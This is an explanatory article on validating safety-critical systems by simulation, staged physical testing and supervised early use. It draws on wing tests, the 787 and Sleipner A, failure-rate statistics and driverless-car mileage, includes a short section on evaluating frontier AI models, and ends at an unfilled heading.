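# Simulation or staged physical testing: how to validate safety-critical systems, and whether frontier AI models can be validated the same way

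## The question and the terms it needs

Safety validation means deciding, before a system goes into service, whether the evidence shows that it is safe enough for its intended use. Aircraft, nuclear reactors, drugs and road vehicles all go through some form of it, and developers now attempt something similar for the most capable AI models. The decision looks similar in each field. A developer has a finished design and simulation results, and someone, often a regulator and sometimes a manager inside the company, must decide whether people may use the system. That person can accept the simulation results, ask for physical tests, or allow limited use under close monitoring.

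### One wing and the evidence about it

When the system is the wing of a new airliner, the decision-maker wants to know whether it will stay intact at two levels of load. Limit load is the highest load the designers expect the aircraft to meet in service, and ultimate load is 150% of that. Keith Button, a journalist who interviewed engineers and regulators for *Aerospace America*, gives the example of a wing that must stay intact at 2.5 times the force of gravity (limit load) and at 3.75 times (ultimate load).

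A simulation runs a mathematical or computational model to predict how a system behaves. Simulating a wing involves two linked calculations. Computational fluid dynamics divides the surrounding air into small cells and calculates the pressures on the wing. Finite element analysis divides the structure into small pieces that meet at points called nodes. In its simplest form, it solves *Ku = f*, where *f* lists the forces on the nodes, *u* their displacements and *K* the stiffness of the structure. Engineers use the displacements to calculate the strains (how much the material stretches relative to its length) and the stresses. The simple form holds only while deflections are small and the material springs back. An airliner's wingtip can move by metres, so *K* changes as the wing bends, and the bending can also change the airflow. *CS 25.301 Loads*, a design rule from the European Union Aviation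 Safety Agency (EASA), requires manufacturers to account for any significant shift in the loads caused by bending.

Verification means showing that a computation correctly solves its equations. For example, an engineer might divide the wing model into smaller and smaller pieces and check that the answer converges. This doesn't require a real wing, and a fully verified simulation can still be wrong about wings because its equations may describe the structure badly.

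Validating a simulation means showing how well it matches the real world for a stated use. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) requires the real quantity to lie within a tolerance of the predicted one, with the tolerance set by the intended use. EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a draft memorandum on structural calculations for large aeroplanes, gives 10% as a commonly accepted difference for strains, though not as a hard limit. The draft was still under review in December 2025, according to EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda*. Because validation is specific to a use, the same model may be good enough for predicting the overall bending of a wing but not the stress in one joint. Validation is also limited to the validation domain, the range of conditions in which someone has compared the simulation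 with real measurements. Agreement within that range does not establish that the simulation is accurate outside it.

Engineers also speak of validating a system, which means showing that the aircraft itself is safe in its intended use. A validated simulation may help show this but is not enough by itself.

Physical testing often begins with a scale model, a smaller version of the object whose behaviour engineers convert to full size using similarity rules. A model wing in a wind tunnel is tested in real air, so engineers don't have to write equations for the turbulence. But the model is the wrong size, and the conversion has to correct for the effect on the airflow. One much-tested shape is NASA's Common Research Model, an airliner designed to cruise at 85% of the speed of sound. Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty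 Quantification Discussion Group*, chose it for a shared exercise in aircraft simulation partly because of its long record of wind tunnel campaigns.

An instrumented test loads or flies the real structure while sensors record what happens. On a wing, engineers usually use strain gauges, which are attached to the surface and measure how much the material stretches. The test is most useful when its results are compared with a pre-test prediction, which analysts finalize before they see the results. EASA asks for this order so that nobody adjusts the simulation, even innocently, to fit the data.

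In a ground test of this kind, the rig pulls the wing with forces that engineers have calculated beforehand, so the test checks the wing's strength but not the calculated loads. If the engineers have misjudged the air loads, the wing can pass the test and still face more severe loads in flight. The European loads rule therefore separately requires measurements in flight, unless the method for calculating the loads has proved reliable.

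Staged testing arranges tests in order of increasing realism or exposure, with a condition to meet before each next step. For structures, manufacturers typically start with small samples of material, called coupons, and work up through structural details to large components, testing fewer specimens at each level. Boeing (2009) reported that it needed a limit-load test of the 787 Dreamliner's wing to clear the aircraft for its first flight, and that it planned the ultimate-load tests required for certification for the following year. Flight testing could therefore begin before the aircraft had met all the requirements for certification. MIT Technology Review reported a plan for six test aircraft and more than 3,000 hours of flight.

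### What happened to the 787

The 787 also shows how physical tests can contradict a model. According to FlightGlobal's timeline, Boeing bent the wings of its static test airframe (a complete structure that never flies) upward by more than 5.2 metres on 21 April 2009, completing the static tests required before first flight. In further bending tests in late May, strain gauge readings did not match the model, and engineers found damage on the upper part of the join between wing and body. Boeing first thought it could still fly the aircraft within a reduced range of speeds and loads. Detailed analysis then narrowed that range until, as the head of its airliner division explained, the company would have learned too little from flying within it.

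The repair put new fittings at 34 places where the wing's lengthwise stiffeners meet the fuselage. According to Aerospace Testing International, Boeing took the modified airframe back to limit load on 30 November, saw no separation of the composite layers, and flew the aircraft on 15 December. Boeing says the static tests were finished by March 2010 and included a load of 150% of the service maximum, which flexed the wings up by about 7.6 metres.

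People drew opposite lessons from this. AIN's *Patience with 787 Delays Running Thin* (2009), a trade press report, blamed computer models that had failed to predict the stress at the join. AVweb's *Boeing's Latest Dreamliner Setback* reported the same doubts, especially about composite materials, along with Boeing officials' reply that the process was working as it should. Both views can be right, because the calculation missed something and a test that Boeing ran before anyone flew caught it.

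The cause also remained in dispute, with Boeing pointing to manufacturing problems and insiders to a design flaw. A design flaw would mean that the analysts had modelled the join badly, whereas with a manufacturing problem they may have modelled the intended join quite well, but the factory built a different one. Testing a built wing can expose either problem, at least when the tested wing has the same fault.

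### Why people disagree

Physical tests are expensive, slow and few in number. EASA accepts that a manufacturer could in principle show compliance by testing alone, but says this is often impractical because of the number of test articles needed to cover every critical condition. Juan Alonso, a professor of aerospace engineering at Stanford, told Button that flying all the manoeuvres for a new aircraft type typically takes 12 to 18 months. Some conditions, such as several simultaneous failures, are too dangerous for a test pilot to fly.

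People can die even in the permitted tests. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet took off at Roswell, New Mexico, with one engine deliberately at idle, in a trial to establish a safe take-off speed. The outer part of one wing stalled, the wingtip struck the runway, and all four people aboard died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Gulfstream had not checked its target speeds by simulation or a physics-based analysis, which could have shown that the pilot could not take off safely at the speed the company wanted.

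That is a strong argument for simulating before physical testing, but a weaker one for replacing the tests with simulation, because the usual methods model airflow poorly near the stall. Alonso estimates that the most common method for new designs gives a maximum lift 10 to 15% away from the figure produced by a more detailed method that needs far more computation. An analysis may therefore be accurate enough to show that a target speed is unattainable but still too rough to certify the speed that replaces it.

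Simulation's greatest strength is coverage. The self-driving car company Waymo had driven over 10 million miles on public roads by February 2019 and over 7 billion in simulation, according to *Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing* (Coley, Fulker and McConachie, 2019). Coley, Fulker and McConachie, who work for simulation firms, argue that complex systems typically fail when several conditions combine, such as bad weather, an odd manoeuvre by another driver and a sensor near the edge of its range. A simulator can produce on demand combinations that rarely occur in road trials.

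But a simulation contains only what its makers put into it, so someone has to think of the odd manoeuvre, or at least write the rules that generate it. The National Research Council notes that computed results almost always depend on uncertain inputs and on approximations that introduce errors. EASA warns that modern software is deceptively simple to use and lets inexperienced analysts produce plausible nonsense. Its checklist for structural models lists joints as needing particular care, and the 787 seems to justify this.

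Physical tests also have errors. A gust or a slight imperfection on the leading edge can shift a flight result, and an analyst who validates a model against one freak measurement will validate the wrong model. Alonso thinks regulators should require a simulation to be only as good as the flight test it replaces.

The two kinds of evidence also depend on each other. Manufacturers commonly use simulation to pick the load cases that look most severe, test those, and assess the rest by calculation. If the simulation is wrong about which cases are severe, they test the wrong ones. EASA therefore wants the test results to be used to check the choice of cases too. This check is only partial, because the tests provide no data on conditions that nobody thought worth testing.

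### Three positions

One view, held mainly by manufacturers and the engineers who build simulation tools, is that simulation suffices wherever developers have validated it. They call the practice certification by analysis, which means showing compliance with a rule mainly by calculation, in place of some physical tests. Bekemeyer and colleagues, whose group includes staff of Boeing, Airbus and NASA, note that aircraft makers have certified large antenna installations this way since the early 2000s, and that the nuclear industry commonly does the same because testing is so risky and expensive. Boeing's chief aerodynamicist for airliners, Rob Gregg, told Button that calculation might eventually replace half of the flight conditions in a certification programme.

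The word "validated" is the difficulty, because manufacturers want to skip tests in conditions where they have no measurements. Bekemeyer and colleagues acknowledge this openly. They seek what they call predictive capability, the ability to predict a system's behaviour, with its uncertainties, in conditions for which nobody has validated the model. This camp and its critics disagree mainly about whether validating a model in some conditions can justify trusting it in others. The answer probably differs between smooth cruising flight and the edge of a stall.

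Regulators tend towards a second view, that a new design needs physical tests however good the calculations look. The US rule, as summarised in *Proof of Structure* (2014), a circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, requires structural tests unless analysis has been shown to be reliable. Willem Doeland, a structures specialist at the European agency EASA, told Button that the further a design moves from what the agency knows, the more testing it wants. Even *Simulation Supporting Certification*, an article from NAFEMS, an association of simulation engineers, holds that in safety-critical areas "the big signoff test isn't going away", though it praises cases where calculation has already replaced testing, such as the check on what a driver can see in a car's mirrors.

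The reason for testing new designs is that a model's past agreement with measurements counts least for them. But a strict rule to "always test a new design" goes further than regulators do. They accept reliable analysis in place of a test, and must then argue about what counts as new. A heavier version of an approved aircraft is partly new, and so is one that has accumulated twenty minor changes. Even a physical test covers only the conditions in which it was run.

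The third view is that neither simulation nor testing is enough without supervised early use, in which a limited group uses the real system while someone watches for harm and can stop the use. Safety researchers are the most likely to hold this view, especially those who study systems whose behaviour depends on the public, such as self-driving vehicles and AI. Drug regulators act on a similar view when they keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. Aviation does this to a small extent too. One of the memoranda that EASA has published in final form covers analysing occurrence reports for unsafe conditions that begin with human performance issues on large aeroplanes.

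Advocates of releasing a system first to a small, supervised group of users can point out that no simulator or test track reproduces the full variety of what people do. But those early users carry part of the risk. Supervision protects them only if harm is quickly noticeable and reversible, and a small group may never encounter a rare failure. Someone also has to decide that the system is safe enough for those first users, which is the original question with fewer people exposed.

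### Frontier AI models

Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at their date, need a different kind of simulation from aircraft. An aircraft simulation replaces the wing with equations. A finished language model is itself software, so its developer can run the real model before release as often as the computing budget allows. Developers instead have to imitate the model's surroundings, which include users with their own purposes, the tools and computer systems the model will operate, and the people who will react to what it does. They do this with invented or recorded conversations and artificial computer environments, so for AI models "simulation" means running the real model in an artificial environment. Coley and colleagues list human behaviour among the hardest things to represent in a simulator for self-driving vehicles. For a vehicle, people are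 moving obstacles with a limited range of actions, whereas a language model's users can ask it for almost anything.

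## Working out how much evidence the safety claim needs

Engineers need to know how strong the safety claim is before they can choose between simulation and physical tests. They can't work out how many tests to run from "this aircraft is safe enough", so the claim needs to state a maximum failure rate. Showing that an aircraft has fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, for example, would take far more testing than anyone could carry out.

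### Turning "safe enough" into a number

A testable claim needs a failure rate and a confidence level. The rate can take several forms, and in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) choose the form based on what the system does. For a system that actively controls a dangerous process, they suggest the rate at which failures occur. For flight controls, they think it may be sensible to count failures per flight instead of per hour, because safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing. For a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, they suggest the probability of failure on demand, because what matters is whether it works when needed.

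US aviation guidance sets the figure for airliners at fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years (this implies that each aircraft flies about nine hours a day). An airliner also has many critical systems, so they consider the requirement reasonable.

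The confidence level limits how often a system that misses the target will pass the test by luck. At 95% confidence, a system whose true failure rate is at the limit passes at most one time in 20. The probability that a system is safe also depends on what people knew about it before the test, so passing at 95% confidence does not mean there is a 95% probability that it is safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016) note in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* that 95% and 99% are widely used levels, but that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components.

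### What a run without failures proves

The simplest test is a series of *n* trials with no failures. Suppose that the trials are independent and that the system has the same probability *p* of failing in each one. The chance that it survives one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it survives all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the worst failure rate that the result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

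(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 50% it becomes 0.7. The choice of confidence level therefore affects the number of trials needed much less than the choice of target failure rate, which can differ by a factor of a million between systems.

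Take a reactor shutdown system that must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The exact equation gives 2,995 demands without a failure, and the shortcut gives 3,000. If testers can stage a realistic demand every ten minutes, they need about three weeks.

Running 3,000 test demands is feasible, but the system has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing without a failure. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has only a 5% chance of passing, while one that is ten times better has a 74% chance. A single failure raises the required number of demands from 3,000 to about 4,700, provided the developers leave the system unchanged. If they repair the fault, they have a slightly different system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can do unlimited damage to reliability, and that only another long run without failures seems able to give confidence in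 the repair.

For the airliner, the evidence is measured in flight hours instead of trials. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of *t* hours without one is e^(−λ*t*). This chance falls to 5% when λ*t* ≈ 3, so demonstrating a rate of one in a billion hours requires about 3 billion failure-free hours. A single aircraft flying continuously would need about 340,000 years. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft above flies about 100 million hours in its lifetime, so the manufacturer would have to fly 30 such fleets to retirement without a catastrophic failure before certifying the first aircraft.

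### Two attempts to find a way round the numbers

Better statistical methods might reduce the amount of testing needed. Two papers from 1993 cover this possibility for software, where every failure comes from a design mistake because code doesn't wear out.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, model a program that receives *K* inputs an hour and fails on each with probability *p*. Its chance of failing within *t* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*). They require a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter per hour than the example above. A program that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years for a single failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

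Reliability growth models use the record of past failures and repairs to predict how reliable a program will be after the latest repair. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as the programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the five other programs in the experiment, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that a trend fitted to a handful of bugs in an unreliable program still holds when the program is almost perfect.

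Faster testing helps when a system rarely receives inputs in service. If it receives only one a day and testers can try one every tenth of a second, the expected wait in Butler and Finelli's calculation falls to about 16 months. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing saves little time. The same arithmetic applies to an AI model's conversations, which a developer can run in bulk. Someone also has to decide whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

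Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which start with a prior belief about the failure rate and update it with test results. If an observer starts with no information and sees a system run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. To have a 50% chance of running for a billion more hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure.

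They also show that testing yields less as a program improves. In tests of a military-style command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 time units between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose from about 6,400 to 74,000. The testing time needed per unit of mean time to failure had roughly tripled, because faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

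Both papers assume a constant failure rate, and Littlewood and Strigini also assume, for the sake of the calculation, that the test inputs resemble those in service. These assumptions are generous. Butler and Finelli note that if the failure rate changes during a flight, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment. And if the test inputs are unrealistic, the count may not measure reliability in service.

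Standards writers have accepted much of this. The aviation software guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit on software errors, because its writers trusted no available method of estimating them. They called for good development practice and documentation instead. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the writers of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommend statistical testing but recognise that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

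### What driverless cars have shown so far

Cars are an intermediate case, because people accept a much higher failure rate on the road than in the air. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they match that rate, and the 3/*n* rule gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

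They call this a lower bound, since real cars will have some fatal crashes. The distances grow quickly when the developer wants to measure the rate, or to show an improvement on human drivers. Kalra and Paddock give these figures at 95% confidence:

| Aim of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
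| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is so much larger because a precise estimate requires observing many failures. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which would occur over 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

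Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached the first figure, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its summary counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, and reports 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. That implies about 3 crashes where 58 would be expected. If none of the three was fatal, the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about level with the human death rate in 2013. If all three were fatal, it would be nearly 2.9. The mileage is therefore not yet enough to show that the cars are safer than human drivers when only deaths are counted.

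The evidence is much stronger for serious injuries and deaths combined. Even the upper bound from three crashes is about 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. The comparison would have to be very unfair to produce a gap that large. One known weakness is that people don't report many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

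An outside study with less data, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found fewer crashes. It compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places. Collision Repair Mag reported the rates as 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for the driverless cars and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The driverless rate is based on 64 crashes, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the overall result. Results varied a lot by city. The driverless rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

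Most of this evidence came after the cars had begun carrying the public. This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock, who said that developers could not drive enough miles before release and suggested supplementing test driving with pilot studies and simulation. The record also applies only to similar driving, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts cautioned that Waymo's cars use only city roads the company has already mapped.

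The cars and their surroundings have also been changing. In July 2026 Waymo was fitting its sixth-generation driving system to a new vehicle and preparing to operate without drivers in four more cities. In a comment that Jones quoted on a mailing list for safety engineers (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025), Lorenzo Strigini stressed that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. He thought its conclusion was right for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident. If each software update resets the count, few of the 271 million miles may apply to the current version. If updates seldom make the system less safe, most of the old miles still provide some evidence, but that is an engineering judgement that cannot be made from the mileage alone.

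### What a few physical tests can do

The static test of an airliner's wing is almost worthless as a statistical sample. With *n* = 1, the equation gives *p* = 0.95, so one surviving wing shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 95% of such wings would break.

Engineers use the test of a whole wing to check an argument they have made on other grounds. A wing breaks when the load on it exceeds its strength. Records from aircraft in service show how often gusts and manoeuvres produce heavy loads, a structural model predicts the strains those loads cause, and tests on small samples show how much the material's strength varies. Together, these can support a claim of a far lower failure rate than testing whole wings and counting the failures could.

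Physical tests can check each part of that argument. Engineers use strain gauges to compare the structural model with a real wing, flight measurements to check the loads, and the test at 150% of limit load to check the margin that allows for errors in both. A single result can expose a mistake, as when the strains in the 787's wing joint differed from what Boeing's model predicted. Agreement between a test and a model is weaker evidence. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can disprove a reliability model but cannot confirm it at failure rates too low to observe.

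The wing test also benefits from continuity, because a structure that holds at 150% of limit load will almost certainly hold at 100%. One severe test therefore covers many milder conditions. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software usually has no equivalent. Its failures come from particular, unobvious combinations of events, and there may be no single measure of stress to increase, so a program can handle many difficult inputs and then fail on an ordinary one.

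The amount of evidence a safety claim needs affects how engineers should design a system as well as how they test it. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends designs whose reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. If the safety argument depends on a number that would take a century to measure, changing the design may be better.

### Evidence that could reduce the testing

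Manufacturers can fairly reply that they have built similar products before, install backups, and understand their designs. Each of these can reduce the testing needed, but each depends on an assumption that also needs evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows how much a reliability claim depends on prior evidence. In a simple version, the observer treats the prior belief as *b* hours of failure-free running and adds them to the *t*₀ hours tested. To claim an even chance of running another million hours without failure after a failure-free test of 1,000 hours, *b* has to be about 999,000. The test then contributes only 0.1% of the combined hours, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

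A manufacturer might justify such a prior by its past successes. If a development method has produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that the next will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next system still has a one in 12 chance of failure. The formula applies only if the new system is of the same kind as the earlier ones, which is doubtful for a new design. Combining a good process with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini expect the improvement to be modest.

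Redundancy looks far more powerful. Suppose three computers vote on every output, so the system fails only when at least two are wrong. If each fails independently with probability *p*, the system fails with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When *p* is one in a million, that is about three in a trillion. Testers may be able to measure *p* for a single computer and then calculate the system's failure probability from it.

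The calculation depends entirely on failures being independent. That is a reasonable assumption for parts that wear out, if they have separate housings and power supplies, but it has failed in experiments on design mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still find clear evidence that writing several versions brings some gain over a single version.

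Testing for independence leads back to the original problem. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and estimate a failure rate hundreds of times lower than the true one.

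A mathematical proof doesn't rely on counting test results, but it covers only what is included in the formal description of the system and its surroundings. Gradually improving a trusted design has a similar weakness, because strengthening one part of a structure can shift strain to another part that wasn't designed to carry it.

The most practical answer may be to design the system so that no single component needs a failure rate too low to prove. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that British nuclear guidance did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 failure-free demands, which is a large but feasible test. If a plant needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years, a shutdown system with that failure rate would fail when needed about once in 100,000 years. This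 calculation assumes that the event causing the emergency does not also disable the shutdown system, as an earthquake could if it damaged the reactor and cut the system's cables.

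## Checking whether a simulation can be believed

When engineers can't run enough trials to count failures, the safety argument rests largely on calculation. They check a calculation in four steps: they confirm that the program solves its equations correctly, confirm that this particular solution is accurate, compare the results with measurements, and ask whether the intended use lies inside the validation domain. The numerical checks come first because a numerical mistake can cancel a mistake in the physics, making the simulation agree with the test by luck.

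### Solving the equations

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) divides verification into two parts. Code verification shows that the program does what its design specifies. Engineers do this partly by giving the program a problem they can solve exactly on paper, such as the bending of a plain beam. Solution verification shows that a particular run is accurate enough. Analysts must repeat it for every run, because even a correct program gives a poor answer if they divide the structure into pieces that are too large.

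The usual method is mesh refinement, which tests whether the answer converges as the pieces get smaller. In a well-behaved problem, the error shrinks in proportion to *h*^*p*, where *h* is the size of the pieces and *p* is the order of accuracy. Halving *h* halves the error if *p* = 1 and quarters it if *p* = 2. The expected *p* comes from theory. A chapter in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* gives *p* = 1 for a finite element calculation with simple shell elements, and *p* = 2 for one common type of airflow solver in smooth flow without shock waves.

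The analyst doesn't know the exact answer, but three meshes are enough to estimate *p*. Suppose the calculated stress is 88 on a coarse mesh, 97 after halving the pieces and 99.25 after halving them again. The changes are 9 and 2.25, so the observed order of accuracy is

*p* = ln(9 / 2.25) / ln 2 = 2

If theory also gives 2, the solution is converging as it should. The remaining error is about 2.25 / (2² − 1) = 0.75, so the exact solution of the equations is about 100.

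If the finest mesh had given 103 instead, the observed order would be only 0.58. That could mean the meshes are still too coarse or the program has a bug. The stress may also have no finite value to converge to, as happens in elastic calculations at a perfectly sharp inside corner. Refining the mesh eventually stops helping, because computers store a limited number of digits and rounding errors come to outweigh the gain.

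Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that engineers can do this kind of checking with high confidence, and that the bottleneck is validation. They are probably right about what the methods can achieve, but that doesn't mean every project uses them.

### The sinking of Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a Norwegian North Sea platform with a concrete base. According to SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, the base had four shafts and 24 cells, each cell 12 metres across, and was meant to carry a deck weighing 57,000 tons. Where three cells met, they enclosed a small triangular space called a tricell. The tricells were open at the top, so once the cells were underwater, seawater filled the tricells and pushed outwards on their walls.

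On 23 August 1991, the builders were adding ballast to lower the base into the water so they could fit the deck. A tricell wall broke and the whole structure sank. It hit the seabed 220 metres down with the force of a magnitude 3 earthquake, and the loss was about $700 million.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* reported three errors found by Statoil, the operator. First, the analysts had divided the structure into 23,000 finite elements, and in the area that failed, the calculated shear forces (forces that act to slide one part of a wall past the next) were only 53% of the correct values. Second, the designers had arranged the steel badly in the corners of the tricells. Third, they had given the joint the same shear reinforcement as the ordinary walls between cells instead of designing it separately.

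Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* reports that the designers left out stirrups, the steel loops that tie a concrete wall together against shear, because the miscalculated load was so low. They relied instead on straight bars with enlarged ends, which were too short to help much. Extending the stirrups higher up the wall, or making the bars about half a metre longer, would have let the tricell withstand roughly another 20 metres of water. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) therefore attributes the accident to two simultaneous errors, one in the analysis and one in the reinforcement.

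The builder, Norwegian Contractors, carried out its own inquiry and reached the same main conclusion. It also commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, which confirmed the cause, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

SINTEF traces the miscalculation to an inaccurate finite element approximation of the tricell. The analysts had solved reasonable equations badly. Refining the mesh around the joint would probably have exposed the problem, and a hand calculation might have too. *NBC Number 06* (2016), a NAFEMS exercise for engineers based on the accident, notes that an engineer can often predict from experience where the critical sections are. NAFEMS also warns that the stresses in ordinary finite elements balance the applied load only approximately, and suggests checking them against simple statics.

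Such a check takes a few lines. Sixty metres of seawater exert a pressure of about 0.6 meganewtons per square metre. If a wall spans 4 metres (a round figure for illustration), each metre of its height carries 2.4 meganewtons, so each end must support 1.2 meganewtons. This result follows from the balance of forces and doesn't depend on any mesh. An analysis with Sleipner's error would give about 0.64 meganewtons at each end, and anyone who had done this calculation would have seen that the analysis was wrong.

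### Comparing the results with measurements

Once the numerical error is small and known, the analyst can compare the simulation with a test. V&V 20, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), defines the comparison error as the simulated value minus the measured one:

*E* = *S* − *D*

Some of this difference may come from sources other than the model's physics. The mesh contributes a numerical uncertainty *u*_num, imperfectly known inputs such as the stiffness of the metal contribute *u*_input, and the measurement contributes *u*_data. If these are independent, they combine as

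*u* = √(*u*_num² + *u*_input² + *u*_data²)

Suppose the simulation gives 104, the test gives 100, and the three uncertainties are 2, 3 and 2. Then *E* = 4 and *u* = √(4 + 9 + 4) ≈ 4.1, so the model's own error is 4 ± 4.1, or about 0 to 8. The National Academies call this error model discrepancy, the gap between model and reality that would remain even with the best possible inputs. If each uncertainty is one standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, the range has roughly a two-thirds chance of containing the true error. Doubling the uncertainty raises that chance to about 95% and widens the range to about −4 to 12.

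A result of 4 ± 4.1 is not a pass just because the range includes zero. By that reasoning, a bad enough test would validate any model. If the measurement uncertainty were 10 instead of 2, the result would be 4 ± 10.6, which also includes zero, but the analyst would learn much less about the model. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022) stress in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* that the procedure estimates the model's error and does not decide whether the model is acceptable. That decision needs a tolerance. The result of 4 ± 4.1 shows that the model is good enough for a tolerance of 15, but doesn't settle whether it is good enough for a tolerance of 5.

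The calculation also shows where more work would help. Halving the input uncertainty reduces the total from 4.1 to 3.2, while halving the numerical uncertainty reduces it only to 3.7. *Comparison of the V&V10.1 and V&V20 Modeling Error Quantification Procedures* (Eça, Dowding and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to a hollow, tapered beam fixed at one end, whose material varies in stiffness. Measuring the stiffness of the actual test beam might be cheaper than refining the mesh again.

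### Keeping the test result out of the model

The comparison needs a prediction made before the test because analysts have so much freedom in building a model. They choose a mesh, a stiffness for the supports and a way to represent each joint, and often several choices are defensible. Suppose these choices give answers anywhere from 92 to 110. An analyst who knows that the test gave 100 can settle in good faith on a set that gives 101, then report an error of 1%. People also tend to look for mistakes when an answer differs from the test result and stop looking when it matches. On the next design, with no test result to guide these choices, the error could easily be 10%.

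Analysts need to know the test conditions, such as the loads the rig actually applied and the dimensions of the wing as built, because otherwise they are predicting a different test. But they shouldn't see how the wing responded.

Calibration, the opposite procedure, means adjusting the model's parameters until its results agree better with measurements. It is a legitimate way to find values that nobody can measure directly, but the measurements used for it can't also serve as evidence that the model is right. ASME's teaching module *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025) accordingly treats validation as a comparison with data not used to develop the model.

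Suppose a wing model predicts that the tip will rise 5 metres, but it rises 5.25 in the test. The analyst can make the model match perfectly by lowering the material's stiffness by about 5%. If the real cause was a joint that flexes more than the model allows, the calibrated model will give the right deflection but the wrong strains near the joint. The analyst could discover this by comparing the model with strain gauge readings that weren't used to calibrate it, but not by checking the tip again.

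Analysts sometimes calibrate a model on half of their data and test it on the other half. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, observe that in groundwater studies the model usually matches the second half poorly, and the modellers then adjust it again. By then they have calibrated it on all of the data and have none left for testing.

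### Where the validation domain ends

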